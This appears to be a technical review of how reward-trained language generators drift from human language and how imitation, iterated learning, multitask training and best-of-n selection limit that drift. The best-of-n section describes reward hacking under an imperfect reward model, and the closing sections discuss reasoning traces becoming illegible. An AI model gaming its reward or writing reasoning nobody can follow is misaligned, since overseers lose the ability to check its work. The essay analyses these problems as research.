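In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarize news articles. The reward was ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by the words it has in common, and in the same order, with a human-written one. For each article, the network wrote one summary by sampling and another by always choosing the most likely word. The second summary's score was the baseline for the first.

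The researchers expected that a summary could score well on ROUGE without being readable, so they combined the reward with imitation of the human summaries:

L = γ L(reward) + (1 − γ) L(imitation)

L(imitation) is the negative log-probability of the human summary. Here γ is a weight, not the discount factor, and the researchers set it to 0.9984. That leaves only 0.0016 for imitation, but the two losses have different scales. If a sampled summary scores 0.05 above the baseline, the multiplier on its update is about 0.05, which is 31 times the 0.0016 multiplier for the human summary. The reward updates also vary in direction between samples and partly cancel, while imitation always pulls towards the human summaries.

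Five people rated each summary of 100 articles for readability and relevance on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The network trained on reward alone had the best automatic scores but the worst ratings. Its most common fault was a string of broken-off sentences at the end. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ends with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." followed by stray words and full stops. It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the mixed network's summary of the same article scored 44.

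The mixed network kept about two fifths of the gain in ROUGE-L and lost none of the readability. Its ratings were only slightly higher than those for imitation alone, and the paper reports no significance test, so the ratings are better evidence that imitation prevents damage from the reward than that the mixture beats imitation. They also can't show how well imitation prevents repetition, because the researchers stopped every network from repeating any three-word sequence. Readable summaries could still be wrong, as when the mixed network's summary of the racing article describes Button as somebody's teammate "in the 11 races in Bahrain".

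### What imitation constrains

The imitation loss, averaged over human texts, equals the entropy of their distribution h plus KL(h ‖ π), where π is the policy. The policy is the second argument, as in the reverse form of the KL penalty. Imitation therefore protects variety but only weakly discourages the generator from also writing text that humans wouldn't.

Suppose a generator writes ordinary text 90% of the time and garbled text 10% of the time. People never write the garbled text, and the reference model gives it a probability of one in a million. The garbled text raises KL(π ‖ ρ) by about 1.06, but it raises the imitation loss by only log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, because it affects that loss only by taking a tenth of the probability away from human text.

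Sullivan and Koller prove that training only on imitation keeps drift within a fixed limit, while training only on a reward for the final answer does not limit it. They measure drift as a divergence with the human distribution as its first argument, as the imitation loss does, so a limit on one also limits the other. A mixed loss has a looser limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the imitation loss has weight α, the best policy's imitation loss can exceed the starting model's by at most 1/α, because a larger rise would outweigh any possible gain in reward.

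Imitation also needs human text, whereas the penalty needs only the frozen model, but the text doesn't have to come from the task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 by PPO on a reward learned from human rankings, and its scores on some reading-comprehension and translation tests fell. They then mixed in updates that raise the probability of GPT-3's original training text. This greatly reduced the declines, and labelers liked the answers no less. Those tests measured skills rather than how the text reads.

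### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, returned to Lee and colleagues' translation game, in which two networks turn French captions into German by way of English. They did not use REINFORCE. Instead, they passed the error in the German back through the English words by an approximation. Their method, SIL, repeats a cycle:

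1. Copy both of the student's networks. The copy is the teacher.
2. Train the teacher for 4,000 steps to produce correct German, with nothing to protect the English.
3. Have the teacher translate French captions into English, always choosing the most likely word.
4. Train the student's first network to imitate these translations for 200 steps.
5. Train the student's second network for 300 steps to translate the student's new English into German.

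The next cycle starts from the improved student. When Lu and colleagues instead reset the student to its original state each time, the German soon stopped improving. SIL uses human text only in the student's original training and needs none during the game.

The method borrows from research on how languages evolve. When each generation learns a language from few examples, regular patterns survive because learners can infer them from a few cases, while an exception has to appear often enough to be learned separately. The short imitation stage is meant to have the same effect. Suppose the teacher has started to write "punk" for "child", as one of Lee and colleagues' networks did. A student that already writes "child" may not see enough examples in 200 steps to switch. The student would pick up a fault that appears in every sentence, such as a missing "the", much more easily, so limited imitation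 should filter it out less well.

Choosing the most likely word also removes the teacher's less likely word choices. If the teacher gives "child" a 60% probability and "punk" 40%, the student trains only on "child", and it would train only on "punk" if the probabilities were reversed.

Lu and colleagues tested these ideas in a toy game. A sender describes an object with five properties in five words, and a receiver reconstructs the object. There are 3,125 objects, but the networks first learned the correct words from only 10 of them and got about 65% of words and properties right. After training on 30 more objects, SIL got more words and objects right than training on the task alone or with a mixed loss. Training the teacher for a moderate length of time worked best, because it learned too little in a short stage and drifted too far in a long one.

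Longer imitation did harm when the student learned to match all of the teacher's probabilities, but not when it copied the teacher's most likely messages, even though longer imitation should have weakened the filter there too. This suggests that much of the filtering comes from choosing the most likely message. Faithful imitation would probably pass on the drift as well, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate a reward-trained model's outputs ended up with the same balance between new skill and forgetting.

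In the translation game, Lu and colleagues compared SIL with a mixed loss that keeps training the networks to imitate the talk transcripts from their original training. The last column shows how often a separate network used the English to pick the right photograph out of 20.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
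| German only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| Mixed loss, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6% |
| Mixed loss, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Mixed loss, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
| SIL | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

SIL produced the best German and kept the English score at its starting level. But with α = 1, the mixed loss scored within a point of SIL on German and did slightly better on both measures of English. SIL mainly protects form, and the photograph test suggests that it preserves meaning without improving it.

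Both methods still failed on unusual words. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, SIL wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". In a study with 22 people, readers preferred the English from SIL and from the mixed loss to that from German-only training in more than 80% of comparisons. They chose SIL's translation over the original network's 60% of the time when they could see the French, but chose the original network's 59% of the time when they couldn't. Lu and colleagues consider the differences among SIL, the mixed loss and the original network inconclusive.

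They also tried a KL penalty, which did worse than no protection on both German and English. This is weak evidence against the penalty in general, because their reference model was a language model trained on captions rather than a frozen copy of the translating network. It had no access to the French sentence, so it could not distinguish a correct translation from any other plausible caption.

### Why the mixed loss can collapse

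The table gives each method's scores at the point where its German was best, so it doesn't show what happens later. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report that the mixed loss suddenly stopped keeping the English natural after about 150,000 steps. A larger α only delayed the collapse, and it made the German worse.

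The researchers compared the directions in which the two losses moved the first network. The directions were unrelated at first, but began to oppose each other when the English collapsed. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the texts, because the network was imitating talks while the game used captions. The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't establish whether the opposition caused the collapse or the collapse caused the opposition. Paulus and colleagues avoided such a mismatch because they had human summaries of the same articles they used for the reward.

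SIL's weakness was that it gave human captions a lower probability than the mixed loss did. The follow-up therefore combines the two methods by adding imitation of human text to the teacher's training, while the student still learns only from the teacher. The combination avoided the collapse and had the highest English BLEU, and its German was about as good as before. Adding human text to the student's examples instead was unstable and worked less well.

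### Several tasks that share the same words

Two networks can develop shared private meanings for words even when they use ordinary grammar and a human vocabulary. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) addresses this by making networks use the same words for several tasks.

They begin with a small game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor presses a button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square. Let p be the probability that the instructor sends the message with the right ordinary meaning, and q the probability that the executor follows the ordinary meaning. They succeed with probability

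pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This equals 1 if both always use the ordinary meanings or both always reverse them. Jacob and colleagues prove that training ends in the reversed code whenever p + q starts below 1. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, for example, the executor understands the words fairly well at first, but the instructor misuses them so often that the executor learns to press blue for "push red".

A second task, with its own instructor but the same executor, makes blue correct for the triangle and red for the square. If both instructors start out alike, the second one initially sends the right message 70% of the time. At first, the two instructors' effects on the executor cancel. But both instructors adapt to the executor, which still leans towards the ordinary meanings, and all three end up using those meanings. The proof covers only this very simple kind of policy and depends on the two instructors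 starting out alike.

The larger experiment used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor network gives orders such as "attack with dragon" and an executor network controls the army. Both networks first learned to imitate people from 76,045 pairs of orders and actions in 5,392 games. They then trained with PPO, receiving a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for anything else. The instructor could choose only from 500 human-written orders, so the language could drift in meaning but not in grammar.

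Jacob and colleagues trained some executors under the original rules and others under three sets of rules that changed which units were strong against which. To test for drift, they paired each executor with an instructor it had never worked with. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| New instructor and rules | Original rules, 15,000 games | Original rules, 45,000 games | Three sets of rules, 15,000 games each |
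|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people, original rules | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| Trained on variant D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on variant E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained on variant F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

The executor trained on several tasks did better with every new instructor, but most of its lead over the first column comes from playing more games. When the total number of games is equal, the lead is 1.5 to 4.2 points. On the three variants, experience with changing rules may also have helped, regardless of how the executor interpreted the orders.

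A direct test of meaning gives clearer evidence. The researchers told the executors to create particular units and added up the probabilities of building the wrong one across unit types. The total was 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after training on three. The meaning of "swordman" changed most, probably because spearmen are slightly stronger in the original game, so an executor that built spearmen instead won more often.

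With this method, a private meaning that helps the networks in one task lowers their reward in another, which discourages them from adopting it. Unlike a KL penalty, the method doesn't measure how far the networks have moved from their starting point. The designer needs human examples to establish the words' meanings at the start, and a set of tasks that use the same words differently. If the same misreading helped in every task, the tasks would not discourage it.

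### Alternating stages in reasoning models

Recent reasoning models also alternate between reward training and imitation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rewards for correct answers and for following the required format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

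The company first trained its next model, R1, to imitate several thousand readable traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included some of R1-Zero's own traces, which people had filtered and corrected. The company then applied reinforcement learning, sampled from the resulting model, kept the acceptable outputs, and used about 800,000 examples for another round of imitation. Lambert reports that roughly three quarters of these examples were reasoning problems and the rest were general requests. The final stage was more reinforcement learning.

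In R1's training, as in SIL, a model trained on reward writes the examples that a later stage imitates. DeepSeek filtered those examples, while SIL relies on keeping the imitation short and choosing likely words. We can't attribute R1's more readable traces to imitation alone, because DeepSeek also added a reward for using a single language.

Other methods combine reward and imitation within a single stage, mainly to help the model solve harder problems. ReLIFT, for example, pauses reinforcement learning to imitate expert solutions to problems the model cannot solve. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that programming errors had weakened the ordinary two-stage training used as the baseline for several of these methods. The more serious error discarded most of the data in each imitation update.

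With the errors fixed, imitation followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 53.2% for the best single-stage method. With a Llama model that had seen less mathematics, the averages on five sets were 43.7% and 21.5%. Imitation had raised that model's success rate on the training problems to about 60% before reinforcement learning began, so rewards were no longer sparse. The single-stage methods the researchers re-ran started with a success rate near zero.

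Limozin and colleagues measured accuracy, length and entropy, but not readability, and their models imitated solutions from R1 rather than from people. The most accurate schedule may not be the best for language, because nothing in it limits drift after the imitation stage ends. Lu and colleagues tested this in the translation game by stopping SIL after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and then training only for the German. Each time, the English deteriorated sharply while the German kept improving.

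## Selecting among the sentences of an unchanged generator

A generator's language can't drift if training never changes the generator. A designer can have an unchanged generator write several possible next sentences and train a second model to choose among them. Alabdulkarim and colleagues tried this on stories. They also fine-tuned the same generator on the verb reward of Tambwekar and colleagues, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two methods.

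### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the verb reward

Both approaches began with a small GPT-2 (117 million parameters) trained to imitate science-fiction plots. The goal was a sentence with a verb from VerbNet's class *admire-31.2* or, in a second set of runs, *discover-84*, which includes "find", "guess" and "solve".

Tambwekar and colleagues had used verb clusters to stop their network from jumping to the ending. Forcing a new verb into a finished sentence did not help GPT-2 reach the goal, so Alabdulkarim and colleagues built the clusters into the reward instead. A sentence gets its verb's full reward if the verb is in the same cluster as the previous sentence's verb or one cluster nearer the goal. If the verb is d clusters nearer, they divide the reward by d, and if it is farther from the goal, the sentence gets nothing. Suppose "meet" is one cluster nearer the goal than "leave" and has a full reward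 of 0.5, while "admire" is three clusters nearer and has a full reward of 0.9. After a sentence with "leave", a sentence with "meet" gets 0.5 and one with "admire" gets 0.3. The sentence with "admire" would get more only if its verb's full reward were over three times that of "meet".

The researchers trained with PPO and the KL penalty of Ziegler and colleagues, with a coefficient of 0.1. Each model then continued 472 opening sentences that it had not seen in training, for up to 15 sentences or until it used a goal verb. Fine-tuning raised the goal rate from 16.74% to 41.95% for "admire" and from 18.86% to 33.47% for "discover". (The paper's introduction gives a rate of 50%, which is higher than either result.)

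Automatic measures suggested that training had not made the language worse. Perplexity was 39.36 before training and 40.03 or 38.95 afterwards, depending on the goal. The share of stories that repeated a four-word sequence fell from 36% to 3% for "admire" and from 34% to 5% for "discover". But readers who compared pairs of stories mostly preferred the model without reward training. The table gives the percentage who preferred each model; the rest called a tie.

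| Quality | Admire: fine-tuned | Admire: original | Discover: fine-tuned | Discover: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 6% | 39% | 16% | 52% |
| Avoiding repetition | 35% | 19% | 63% | 26% |
| Plausible order of events | 19% | 32% | 23% | 48% |
| Sentences that fit their neighbours | 16% | 39% | 16% | 55% |

One of the fine-tuned model's stories contains the words "I kept saying i kept from murdered like an fleas". Alabdulkarim and colleagues do not state which text they used to measure perplexity. If they used human-written stories, perplexity, like an imitation loss, would barely reflect garbled output.

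### A second model that picks the sentence

The selector works with the original GPT-2, whose parameters stay frozen. At each point in the story, the system goes through these steps:

1. GPT-2 writes 25 candidates. A program discards those without a verb or a complete sentence and cuts the rest down to one sentence.
2. The selector scores each candidate against a knowledge graph, a list of facts such as (Anna, met, Tom) that another program extracts from the story as it grows.
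3. A rule removes every candidate whose verb is not in the next cluster towards the goal. If this would remove all of them, the system takes the candidate with the highest estimated reward instead.
4. The system adds the chosen sentence to the story and its facts to the graph.

The selector is a deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table in Q-learning. For each candidate, it learns to predict the reward plus 0.99 times the best score available at the next step. It has only 177,750 trainable parameters.

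This target adds up future rewards, so positive verb scores would favour delaying the ending. The formula as printed never gives positive scores, so it favours ending the story soon. The cluster rule limits both tendencies.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues also trained a selector that used only the latest sentence, without the graph. They also combined the full selector with the fine-tuned GPT-2.

| System | Goal reached: admire | Goal reached: discover | Average sentences: admire | Average sentences: discover |
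|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 16.74% | 18.86% | 15.01 | 15.26 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 41.95% | 33.47% | 8.67 | 9.71 |
| Original with selector, no graph | 72.25% | 96.19% | 4.54 | 4.56 |
| Original with selector | 91.74% | 98.09% | 4.84 | 4.72 |
| Fine-tuned with selector | 94.70% | 98.73% | 5.11 | 4.38 |

The researchers say they averaged the lengths only over stories that reached the goal. But an average of 15 sentences for the original GPT-2 would then mean that nearly every success came at the last moment, so those two figures probably include failures.

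The selector's stories reach the goal very often, but they are very short. In one, a scientist works in a cavern under guard, Alex asks what will happen when something called the Manbot is removed, and the story ends with "Hedgwick believes that Blake will survive." The goal was admiration, and the verb "believes" apparently counted as reaching it. The selector without a graph reached the same goal with "Alex does not believe her and Cameron does not believe her."

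### How much the selector learned

The high goal rates are weak evidence of learning, because 25 candidates per step make the goal easy to reach. The original GPT-2 failed to reach "admire" in 83.26% of its stories. Suppose every sentence it wrote had the same chance of containing a goal verb, and a simple program checked all 25 candidates at each step and chose any that contained a goal verb. The program would fail in only 0.8326²⁵, or about 1%, of stories, and its successful stories would average about 4.6 sentences including the opening, close to the selector's 4.84. For "discover", the same calculation gives a failure rate of 0.5% and an average of 4.3 sentences. Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested neither such a program nor the cluster rule without the network.

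Readers preferred the selector's stories to those of the original GPT-2. For "admire", 58% preferred the selector's grammar and 13% preferred the original's. For "discover", the figures were 72% and 9%. The selector was also preferred for order and for how well neighbouring sentences fitted together. But readers were often comparing a story of under five sentences with one about three times as long, and a longer story has more room for mistakes. The researchers also chose openings from which all the trained systems had reached the goal.

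The study had 64 participants, who each compared five pairs, so each percentage is based on only 31 or 32 judgments. The paper marks every comparison as significant at the 0.01 level, including a tie at 29.03% of the votes each, which can't be right. By an ordinary sign test, the selector's lead over the original GPT-2 on grammar is significant at that level for both goals. Its lead on avoiding repetition for "admire" is about nine readers to eight, which could easily be chance.

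The benefit of the knowledge graph is also uncertain. The graph raised the goal rate by 19 points for "admire" but by 2 for "discover". Readers thought neighbouring sentences fitted together better with the graph for "admire" (45% against 23%), but better without it for "discover" (44% against 28%).

The most informative comparison uses the same selector with both versions of GPT-2, because the stories are then about equally long. For "admire", 61% of readers thought the original GPT-2's sentences fitted together better, and 10% preferred the fine-tuned version's. For "discover", the figures were 56% and 16%. Readers also preferred the original on grammar, order and repetition, even though its stories repeated four-word sequences more often. Reward training had therefore made GPT-2's language worse, and selection could not correct this.

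### Choosing among captions

Lazaridou and colleagues found a similar pattern in their picture game, where a speaker describes one of two pictures to a listener. They started with a network trained to caption single pictures and adapted it to the game in several ways. They trained some speakers further on the reward, with or without a KL penalty, and others on the reward and human captions together. The remaining speakers left the captioner frozen and learned to pick one of 20 captions it had written, a method the researchers call reranking.

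Two kinds of reranker can select a caption to help a listener pick the right one of two pictures. The "product of experts" scores how well a caption's words suit the two pictures, and can multiply this score by the caption's probability under the captioner. The "noisy channel" always multiplies that probability by the estimated chance that a listener would choose the right picture after reading the caption.

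The table shows how often people chose the right picture on the harder pairs. The last two columns measure drift in form and in literal meaning, where lower numbers mean more drift.

| Speaker | People correct | Log-probability of message | Log-probability given the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner alone | 78% | −8.6 | −7.7 |
| Reward only | 62% | −442.0 | −279.6 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 69% | −11.8 | −10.8 |
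| Reward and captions, caption weight 0.1 | 71% | −18.1 | −19.7 |
| Reward and captions, caption weight 1 | 69% | −10.7 | −10.6 |
| Product of experts, ignoring caption probability | 81% | −10.2 | −8.8 |
| Product of experts, using caption probability | 78% | −9.0 | −7.9 |
| Noisy channel | 86% | −10.0 | −8.6 |

Every speaker whose captioner trained on the reward did worse with people than the original captioner. The network trained on both captions and reward, with a caption weight of 0.1, reached 94% with the listener trained alongside it, so much of what it learned was useful only to that listener. The noisy channel was the only reranker in the table that beat the original captioner by a statistically significant margin.

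The rerankers' advantage comes partly from freezing the captioner, but they also received both pictures, while the fine-tuned captioners received only the target and had to learn from the reward which details usually distinguish it. Lazaridou and colleagues acknowledge that the drift scores are also biased towards the rerankers, because the rerankers' captions come from a model much like the scoring model.

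Selection also can't guarantee that a message is true. The caption describing a tent "in the tree" came from the product of experts that ignored caption probability. Better candidates helped a lot. Human success rose to 93% when the same kind of reranker chose among captions people had written.

Human success also rose when the reward came from a fixed listener, trained beforehand on human captions, instead of one that learned during the game. It went from 81% to 86% for the product of experts and from 69% to 75% for reward training with a KL penalty.

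### A limit for each sentence but not for the story

Selection limits how often an unlikely sentence is chosen, even if the selector is bad. The selector can pick only what the generator has written, and the chance that a particular sentence appears among n candidates is at most n times its probability under the generator. With 25 candidates, a garbled sentence with a probability of one in a million is chosen at most 25 times in a million. Reward training sets no such limit. But the limit helps little if the generator often writes badly. If 2% of its sentences are garbled, about 40% of batches of 25 contain at least one, and a selector with a flawed score may choose it.

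Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a limit on the KL divergence from the original generator. If the selector always takes the highest-scoring of n candidates, the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

The true divergence can be much lower than this formula gives, though many earlier papers treated the formula as exact. If a generator has only two possible outputs, each with a probability of one half, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however many candidates it writes, while the formula gives 2.26 for 25 candidates.

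This limit covers a single choice, so for a text chosen block by block, Beirami and colleagues multiply it by the expected number of blocks. Four choices, each among 25 sentences, have a limit of about 9, and 15 choices have a limit of about 34. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 when they trained GPT-2 to write cheerful text. Each choice can make a sentence up to 25 times as likely as before, so four choices can make a particular sequence of four sentences up to 390,625 times as likely.

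A story can therefore be strange even though each sentence is an ordinary continuation of the one before. Suppose the selector looks for verbs that lead to admiration. It might produce a story in which Anna buries her husband, the priest greets Tom, Tom asks the priest to dance, and the priest loves the music. Each step is possible and the last verb meets the goal, but the story is no longer about Anna. The generator also continues from the chosen sentences, so one odd choice makes later candidates more likely to be odd. Alabdulkarim and colleagues noticed that longer stories strayed further from their topic even while the verbs kept moving towards the goal.

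Choosing once among 25 complete stories would keep the limit at 2.26 for the whole text. If every opening were equally promising, about 99% of such batches from the original GPT-2 would contain a story that reaches "admire". The drawback is that the model would have to write 25 complete stories, most of them 16 sentences long, to keep one.

More candidates also weaken the protection. The table shows how often the selector chooses each of the three texts from the KL penalty example, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 1.5.

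| Candidates | Ordinary, misses the goal | Ordinary, reaches the goal | Odd, extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 40.5% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 7.2% | 90.4% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that choosing the best of N with an imperfect reward model leads to reward hacking when N is large. One advantage of this selection over the KL penalty is that it uses only the order of the rewards. Raising the odd text's reward from 1.5 to 150 would change nothing in this table, whereas under the penalty the generator would produce the odd text almost every time.

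### What selection costs

Alabdulkarim and colleagues' selector needs 25 candidates for each sentence it keeps, so the unchanged generator must write about a hundred sentences for a story with four new ones. A fine-tuned generator would write only four. The unchanged generator repeats this extra work for every story, although it can write the candidates in parallel.

A selector that can score unfinished text needs fewer candidates than one that scores only finished text. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a scorer to predict the final reward if the unchanged generator completed the text. This prediction is a potential, like the chance of success from a half-finished solution. The system generates several candidate blocks of tokens, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. All the candidates extend the same text,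 so ranking them by potential gives the same choice as ranking them by the change in potential.

With a reward for longer replies, choosing among six candidates per block did about as well as choosing among 50 complete replies. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that four candidates for each block of 16 tokens did better than 16 complete replies when the aim was to raise the lowest of several rewards.

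The saving depends on how well the scorer judges partial text. When Mudgal and colleagues used a reward for helpful and harmless replies, choosing block by block improved on the original generator but did not match choosing among complete replies. Even on finished replies, their scorer agreed with human preferences on 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model it had learned from.

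A separate selector can also keep working when the generator it was trained for is replaced. Mudgal and colleagues used their scorer with a different language model without retraining it, and it still performed about as well as selection among complete replies. Some fine-tuning of the generator can also reduce the number of samples needed. Eight candidates per block from a generator already trained by direct preference optimization did about as well as 32 from the original, at a similar total divergence.

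### When no candidate makes progress

Selection fails when none of the candidates is useful. If each candidate independently has a probability α of moving the story forward, all k of them fail with probability (1 − α)ᵏ. With 25 candidates and α = 0.1, this is about 7%, so a story that needs four such steps in a row succeeds about 74% of the time. With α = 0.01, all 25 fail 78% of the time, and the same story succeeds only about 0.2% of the time. Fine-tuning can make useful candidates more common by raising α, which selection leaves unchanged.

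When no candidate sentence raises the potential, the selector must still pick one, and it may pick a repetition. Suppose Anna and Tom are engaged and there are two candidates. One is a quarrel that lowers the potential but would lead to a wedding, and the other is a second announcement of the engagement, which leaves the potential unchanged. The selector picks the announcement because it looks only one sentence ahead, and it can repeat this choice until the story reaches its maximum length.

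In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how often each kind of failure occurs in software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, the small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% in one attempt. With eight attempts, at least one was correct for 79.0% of tasks, and a selector without access to the final tests chose a correct one for 76.4%. In 89% of the tasks that the system still failed, none of the eight attempts was correct, so a better selector could not have helped. With sixteen attempts, the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt rose only to 79.2%.

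The selector can be the weak point instead. It achieved only 24% of the possible gain when choosing among a different model's attempts, whose ceiling was also about 79%. This rose to 40% when the selector was also given the rest of the project's code. A story selector that uses only verbs is limited in a similar way, because the information it needs to reject a bad sentence is elsewhere in the story.

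Lazaridou and colleagues expected reranking to do poorly with a general model such as GPT-2, whose samples may have nothing to do with the task. The samples from their captioner at least described the right picture. Current models can follow instructions, so the designer can also improve the candidates by changing the instructions, without training the generator.

*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to control suspense and humour. A model trained on human-written stories predicts how suspenseful or funny the next segment should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. An unchanged generator, such as GPT-5.5, receives the predicted score and writes six versions of the segment. Another language model rates them, and the system keeps the version whose rating is closest to the prediction. Because the system selects for a particular score rather than the highest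 one, it doesn't favour a punchline in every segment.

This brought the rise and fall of suspense and humour 12 to 35% closer to that in human-written stories and largely preserved coherence. Fine-tuning the generator on human stories sometimes came as close but lowered coherence by up to 30%. In tests on suspense, giving the generator the target score worked better than selection alone, which fits the idea that instructions make useful candidates more common.

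The same language model chose the segments and rated the final stories, so some of the measured gain may reflect that model's biases. On pairs of clearly different stories, its ratings matched the majority of five human readers 82.5% of the time for suspense and 72.2% for humour. Long stories remained a problem. Giving the predictor the story's level of suspense so far helped significantly on one segment of a human-written story, but not when the system wrote the whole continuation, possibly because small errors accumulated across segments.

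## What it costs in reward to keep language ordinary

Every method of keeping a generator's language ordinary restricts what it can write, which may rule out some of the text with the highest reward. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, however, the extra rewards for plain English also improved the German. Reasoning traces are a harder test because designers usually reward only the final answer, so a model might earn more reward with working that nobody else can follow.

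Some current models use odd language in their reasoning. Sullivan and Koller quote reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Users also see milder oddities in what models write to them. For example, in "Claudish," a nickname for the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge.

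### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller measure drift over the whole response, which consists of a trace z and an answer y to a question x:

LD(π) = E KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

Here π is the model, E is an average over questions, and P is the distribution of what people would write. Nobody knows P, but the proofs need only a few assumptions about it, mainly that texts have a limited length and that people have at least a tiny chance of writing any given text.

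The reward R(π) is the probability of a correct answer. Sullivan and Koller treat a training run as a sequence of models. With outcome rewards, R never falls from one model to the next. With imitation, the loss on the kind of text the model imitates never rises. They prove three results:

| Result | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Outcome rewards permit unlimited drift | sup LD(πₙ) = ∞ |
| Imitation keeps drift below a fixed limit | LD(πₙ) ≤ γ, with γ finite |
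| Any cap on drift also caps the reward | for every ε there is a δ > ε such that the best R with LD ≤ δ exceeds the best R with LD ≤ ε |

Drift under outcome rewards has no limit because the reward doesn't depend on the trace. Suppose a question has two possible traces, one plain and one garbled, both followed by the right answer. People write the plain one 99% of the time. A model that reverses these percentages, writing the garbled one 99% of the time, has a drift of 4.5. Each further tenfold cut in the probability of the plain trace adds about 2.3 to the drift, while the reward stays at 1.

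This proof compares a starting model with a drifted one. It shows what the reward permits, but not that gradient updates would lead from the first model to the second. Sullivan and Koller accept this, and add that a particular imitation run may drift further than a particular run with outcome rewards.

The limit for imitation is finite but can be enormous. It grows with the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of a text's probability among people to its probability in the training data. If each token of a 200-token text is half as likely in the training data as among people, the ratio for that text is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. A model that memorizes its examples can also break the proof's assumption, because its loss on new text of the same kind rises.

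The result with the most serious implications for designers is that no model within a cap on drift can earn the maximum reward. A model with the maximum reward never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so the formula divides by zero and the model's drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this perfect model into the best model within the cap would raise the reward, so the mixture's drift must exceed the cap.

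### Drift that leaves every sentence readable

The argument about caps would work even if there were no trace. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the required drift can come from the answers, but maintain that this still counts as language drift. When people usually get a problem wrong, the working they write leads to the wrong answer, so a model that keeps this working but gives the right answer must have changed what the working means.

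A model has another option, which is to write the working of the few people who get the problem right. Suppose people answer a question correctly with probability h and the model has to do so with probability R. Under Sullivan and Koller's definition, the least drift that allows this is

h log(h/R) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − R))

The model reaches this minimum by matching the proportions in which people write different correct solutions, and likewise for wrong ones. The table shows the minimum for three questions.

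| People who answer correctly | Model correct 90% of the time | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 1.61 | 2.76 |
| 0.1% | 2.29 | 4.59 | 6.89 |

This drift doesn't require odd words, since even in the last row every solution is one that a person might write. The theorem therefore establishes a conflict between earning reward and writing the way people do, mistakes included, but not between reward and readability.

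The measure can even assign less drift to a model that often writes gibberish than to one that writes clearly. A model that writes gibberish half the time and otherwise writes exactly as people do has a drift of log 2, or 0.69, while a model that raises accuracy from 50% to 99% with clear human solutions has a drift of at least 1.61.

Sullivan and Koller point out that they haven't established how steeply reward rises with drift in practice. The table gives only a lower limit in a simple case, and a real training run may drift much further than it needs to.

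Their divergence also runs in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty, KL(π ‖ ρ), where ρ is the reference model. In the usual direction, perfect accuracy requires only a finite divergence. If the reference model answers a question correctly with probability p, the policy that keeps only its correct answers has a divergence of log(1/p), or 6.9 when p is 0.001. Allowing more than that brings no further reward, so the theorem about caps doesn't carry over to the usual penalty.

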